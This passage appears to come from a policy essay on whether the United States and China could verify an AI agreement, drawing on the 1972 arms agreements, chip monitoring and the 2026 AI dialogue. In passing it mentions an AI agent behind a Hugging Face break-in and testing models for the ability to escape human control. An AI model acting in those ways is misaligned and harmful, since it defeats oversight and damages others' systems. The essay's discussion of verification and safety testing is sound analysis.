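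Declaring the locations of the largest data centres would add little to the risk of a missile strike, because satellites already show where they are. Declaring smaller sites that a rival might not have found would add more. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes placing data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. This would not make an attack less likely.

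*Superintelligence Strategy* lists cooling, power supplies and the software that deals with faulty chips among the possible targets for a hacker or saboteur. Details of these systems, or of how the machines are connected, would be more useful for planning a covert attack than the building's address. The draft treaty's register would include the connections between chips.

Mueller observes that openness about AI development may reduce a rival's suspicion but tends to increase its ability to attack. In the first row of the table, monitoring reduced the value of a break-in from 11 to 5. If the monitoring data also raised the value of the option to sabotage from 2 to 6, the value of the break-in would rise to 9, making it worthwhile again.

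Negotiators could reduce this risk by limiting which details leave the site. The rival government could receive the location, power capacity and number of chips, while network diagrams, software versions and maintenance schedules stayed on site. Inspectors have a reason to know how the chips are connected, because this helps show whether the chips could train one large model together. They could examine the diagrams under supervision and report only their conclusion, although they might remember some of what they saw.

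## Do the conditions for such a bargain exist between the United States and China?

The United States and the Soviet Union made their 1972 agreements in favourable conditions. Both had good satellites and had tolerated each other's for about ten years. Their arsenals were roughly equal in strength, the weapons belonged to their governments, and they could reach an agreement without anyone else. Only some of these conditions exist between the United States and China.

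| Condition | 1972 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have capable sensors | Satellites could count the launchers that the agreements limited | Holds for large data centres, fails for the chips inside and the work they do |
| Both sides tolerate the monitoring | About ten years of practice | Largely holds for satellites, fails for devices inside data centres |
| Governments own what they limit, and it has no civilian use | True of missile launchers | Fails |
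| The two sides are roughly equal | Each was ahead in some weapons | Fails for chips, disputed for models |
| A small lead is worth little | Either side could retaliate after an attack | Disputed |
| Two countries are enough | Other nuclear forces were small | Probably enough to begin with |

### Sensors and tolerance

China and the United States both operate reconnaissance satellites and can buy pictures from private companies. During the test ban talks of the 1990s, China complained that only a few countries had such sensors. It is now one of those countries, so it has less reason to object.

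Tolerance of monitoring does not extend to the inside of data centres. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia and discouraged its customers from buying H20 chips on the mere suspicion that the chips had tracking functions. Washington would probably react just as badly to Chinese devices in American data centres. Monitoring through chips is also new. Nvidia announced its chip-reporting service only a year ago, whereas the 1972 agreements came almost twelve years after the first CORONA film.

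China would also give up more secrecy than the United States in an exchange of information, as the Soviet Union would have under Eisenhower's 1955 proposal. American data centres appear in building permits, company announcements and local newspapers, so if the two governments exchanged lists of their sites, Washington would probably learn more than Beijing. China might therefore want something in return.

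### Privately owned chips

In 1972 the American and Soviet governments could make promises about their own missile silos. Most AI chips belong to companies, so the US government would need legal power to make Microsoft or Google declare theirs. It does not have a full count even for its own use, because President Trump revoked the order that required companies to report large computing clusters.

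Arms control agreements have covered private companies before. Soviet inspectors spent years at the gate of the Hercules plant in Utah, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial chemical plants. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would base an AI inspection body on the organisation that implements that convention, especially the way it involves industry, but they explain that the fit is imperfect. Sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, so inspectors only have to find out whether it is present. At a data centre, they might have to judge whether a model's abilities are dangerous. This is another reason to begin by counting chips, which requires no such judgement.

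On 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo argues that verification technology would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. The request is evidence that not all developers would resist monitoring, but supporting research on such tools is a much smaller commitment than letting a Chinese device into an American data centre. The chip industry's association has also resisted the Chip Security Act, whose demands are milder than such access.

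Civilian use also means that limits would do more economic harm. A freeze on AI chips would restrict products that companies sell every day, whereas a freeze on missile launchers did not deprive anyone of a useful service. Declaring the chips would do much less harm, and governments can agree to observe something without limiting it, as the Open Skies members did.

### Can a leader and a follower agree on a limit?

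The Interim Agreement of 1972 left the Soviet Union with about 50 percent more land-based missile launchers than the United States. Washington could accept this partly because the agreement did not restrict missiles with several warheads, where the United States was ahead, so each side kept an advantage it valued.

The gap in AI chips is larger and favors the United States. Even Huawei's big campus in Inner Mongolia is much smaller than the largest American site, and Epoch AI's projection for the campus's next building implies that each of Huawei's new chips has about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. The gap between the two countries' models is harder to measure and may be much smaller, as DeepSeek's R1 suggested.

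How much this inequality matters depends on what the agreement limits. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the United States has ten million AI chips and China has one million.

- **A freeze** would keep the American lead at ten to one. China would have little reason to accept it. The Soviet Union rejected an American freeze proposal in 1964, when it had far fewer long-range missiles, although it objected to the inspections as well.
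- **An equal ceiling** of five million chips would make the United States switch off half of its chips while China could acquire five times as many as it has. Washington would almost certainly refuse.
- **A limit on the size of a training run** would apply to both countries in the same way, and companies in both can already exceed the limit in the draft treaty. The United States would still have ten times as many chips for running finished models.

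The limit on training runs looks easiest to negotiate but is the hardest to check from outside. The 1972 negotiators did not have this problem, because the launchers they were willing to limit were also easy to count.

While Chinese companies depend on American chips, Washington can restrain them through export controls without offering anything in return. As Huawei makes more and better chips, those controls will matter less and Washington will have more reason to negotiate. China would also have its own chip production to limit, as the Soviet Union had its own missiles. But a larger Chinese industry would make monitoring harder, because the United States cannot ask Huawei for its sales records. How quickly Huawei can catch up is disputed.

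The United States is not currently offering to trade away its chip export controls. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that American officials kept them out of the September talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen the subject. The United States tightened the controls again shortly before the two presidents met in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026).

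The value of a lead in AI is also disputed. By 1972 each superpower could have retaliated after a first strike, so a hundred extra missiles would not have let either dominate the other. Some researchers expect a lead in AI to matter more, because a model that is good at AI research could help build a better successor, and a lead of a few months might then grow until nobody could close it. That would give the leader little reason to stop and the follower a strong reason to cheat.

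The opposing argument is that leads in AI do not last, because competitors can study published research, train on a leading model's answers or steal its weights. If so, both countries would give up less by accepting limits. A government that is unsure of winning may also prefer agreed limits to the risk of losing.

The two governments' beliefs will matter more than which argument is correct. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A president with that view is unlikely to accept a limit that binds the United States more tightly than China.

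### Would an agreement need other members?

The 1972 agreements did not cover the British, French and Chinese nuclear forces, which were small. An AI agreement could likewise begin with the two leading countries. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) relies on a coalition that the United States and China would lead.

An agreement between only the United States and China might not be enough for long. The most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, and American companies can train models in data centres in the Persian Gulf. The agreement could cover every chip that American and Chinese companies own, wherever it is, but inspectors would still need permission from the country hosting the data centre.

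Past treaties seem to offer little help with an agreement among more than two countries. In the Uppsala University database, which covers treaties from 1959 to 2015, every clause on interference or concealment comes from a bilateral treaty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a many-member AI treaty with such protection would be new.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is an exception in that it bans interference with national technical means, but it has no general ban on concealment. The treaty is not in force, so nobody knows how well its members would obey the ban on interference.

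A stronger counterexample is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed in 1990 to limit tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. It took effect in 1992. Article XV forbids members to interfere with one another's "national or multinational technical means" or to use concealment that impedes verification. The Uppsala count must therefore have omitted the treaty or classified it differently. Russia withdrew in 2023, but the clauses had bound about thirty countries for years.

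Clauses of this kind can therefore work in a larger treaty, but they do less for members that have no satellites. Commercial satellite images reduce that disadvantage, and the European treaty's reference to multinational means would let allies share sensors. Most members would still need an international body to do much of the monitoring. In the Uppsala data, 47.4 percent of multilateral treaties relied on inspectors from an international institution, compared with 4.9 percent of bilateral ones. These institutions also used remote monitoring, such as permanently running cameras, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly.

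Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a global network that would collect electricity data, chip export records, cloud usage patterns and voluntary reports from equipment. It might struggle to find staff. They note that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer working on the leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

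Official cooperation on AI began with nuclear weapons. In November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use them. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggests building on this agreement about AI in nuclear command and control.

The current dialogue came out of a May 2026 summit in Beijing. China announced it as a formal result, while the United States at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

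At those talks the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency", but Stanciuc reports that he presented the idea as a communication channel and not as anything like a treaty.

The two governments adopted a version of this during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which promises a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), has the same two commitments but uses the ordinary term. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*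 (Wu, 2026), an Associated Press story, adds that the two countries also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

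Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance reported that they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, but Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The results of the November round of the AI dialogue are not publicly clear.

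None of these steps is described as monitoring, and none gives either country a way to check what the other says. If Washington had used the channel in July to tell Beijing that the AI agent behind the Hugging Face break-in was American, it might have prevented a false accusation, but Beijing would have had to take Washington's word for it. The promise about military decisions is even harder to verify, because it concerns what happens inside each country's chain of command.

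The channel could still be a step towards verification. In September 1971, eight months before the arms agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to warn each other immediately of certain nuclear accidents. They also promised to give advance notice of launches that would send missiles beyond their own territory towards the other country. Radar could confirm that a launch had happened as announced. If AI notices eventually covered things the other side could observe, such as the opening of a large data centre, satellites could check them in the same way.

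Talks may also give a government some information it would otherwise seek by spying. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Washington to take part, but Beijing may say less if it believes their purpose is to collect intelligence.

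The choice of negotiators limits what the talks can achieve. American military and intelligence agencies helped prepare the arms talks that led to the 1972 agreements, and they knew what their satellites could detect. Trade officials can arrange an exchange of warnings, but they would need much more help from those agencies to negotiate rules for sensors. A tariff dispute might also interrupt an AI dialogue held within trade negotiations.

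### Modest first steps

The easiest proposals are to share knowledge about dangers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two countries share selected information about new threats and about how to detect dangerous abilities in models, such as helping to discover new pathogens or escaping human control. Officials could discuss the sensitive matters and leave the rest to meetings of independent experts. Bessent also said before the Shenzhen summit that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.

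Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (*What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?*, Caixin, 2026) goes further and proposes that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government would presumably enforce these duties at home, so neither would be verifying the other's compliance. But both countries would have test records that a later agreement could use.

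A group that includes Chinese and Western scholars has begun to work on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published five days after the Shenzhen summit, examines how broad aims such as "we develop AI responsibly" could become concrete claims that someone can check, such as "this building contains 76,000 AI chips". It considers approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which it treats as complementary, and acknowledges that some are much less mature than others. The paper does not represent either government's position, but it shows that experts from both countries can discuss verification in practical terms.

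The paper also looks at how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, likewise consider verification mechanisms a suitable subject for joint research. Joint work on them is less likely than some other kinds of safety research to help a rival build more dangerous models. It could still reveal something about chips or security, so the researchers would have to choose their equipment carefully.

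War on the Rocks describes a possible next stage in which an agreement would require known data centres to produce logs of their use. Chips that can attest to their work without revealing the details would come later. A small trial, like the American and Soviet measurements at each other's nuclear test sites, could come before both. American and Chinese engineers could install a power meter and a network tap in one small data centre in each country, use them to monitor unimportant work, and let both sides try to defeat them.
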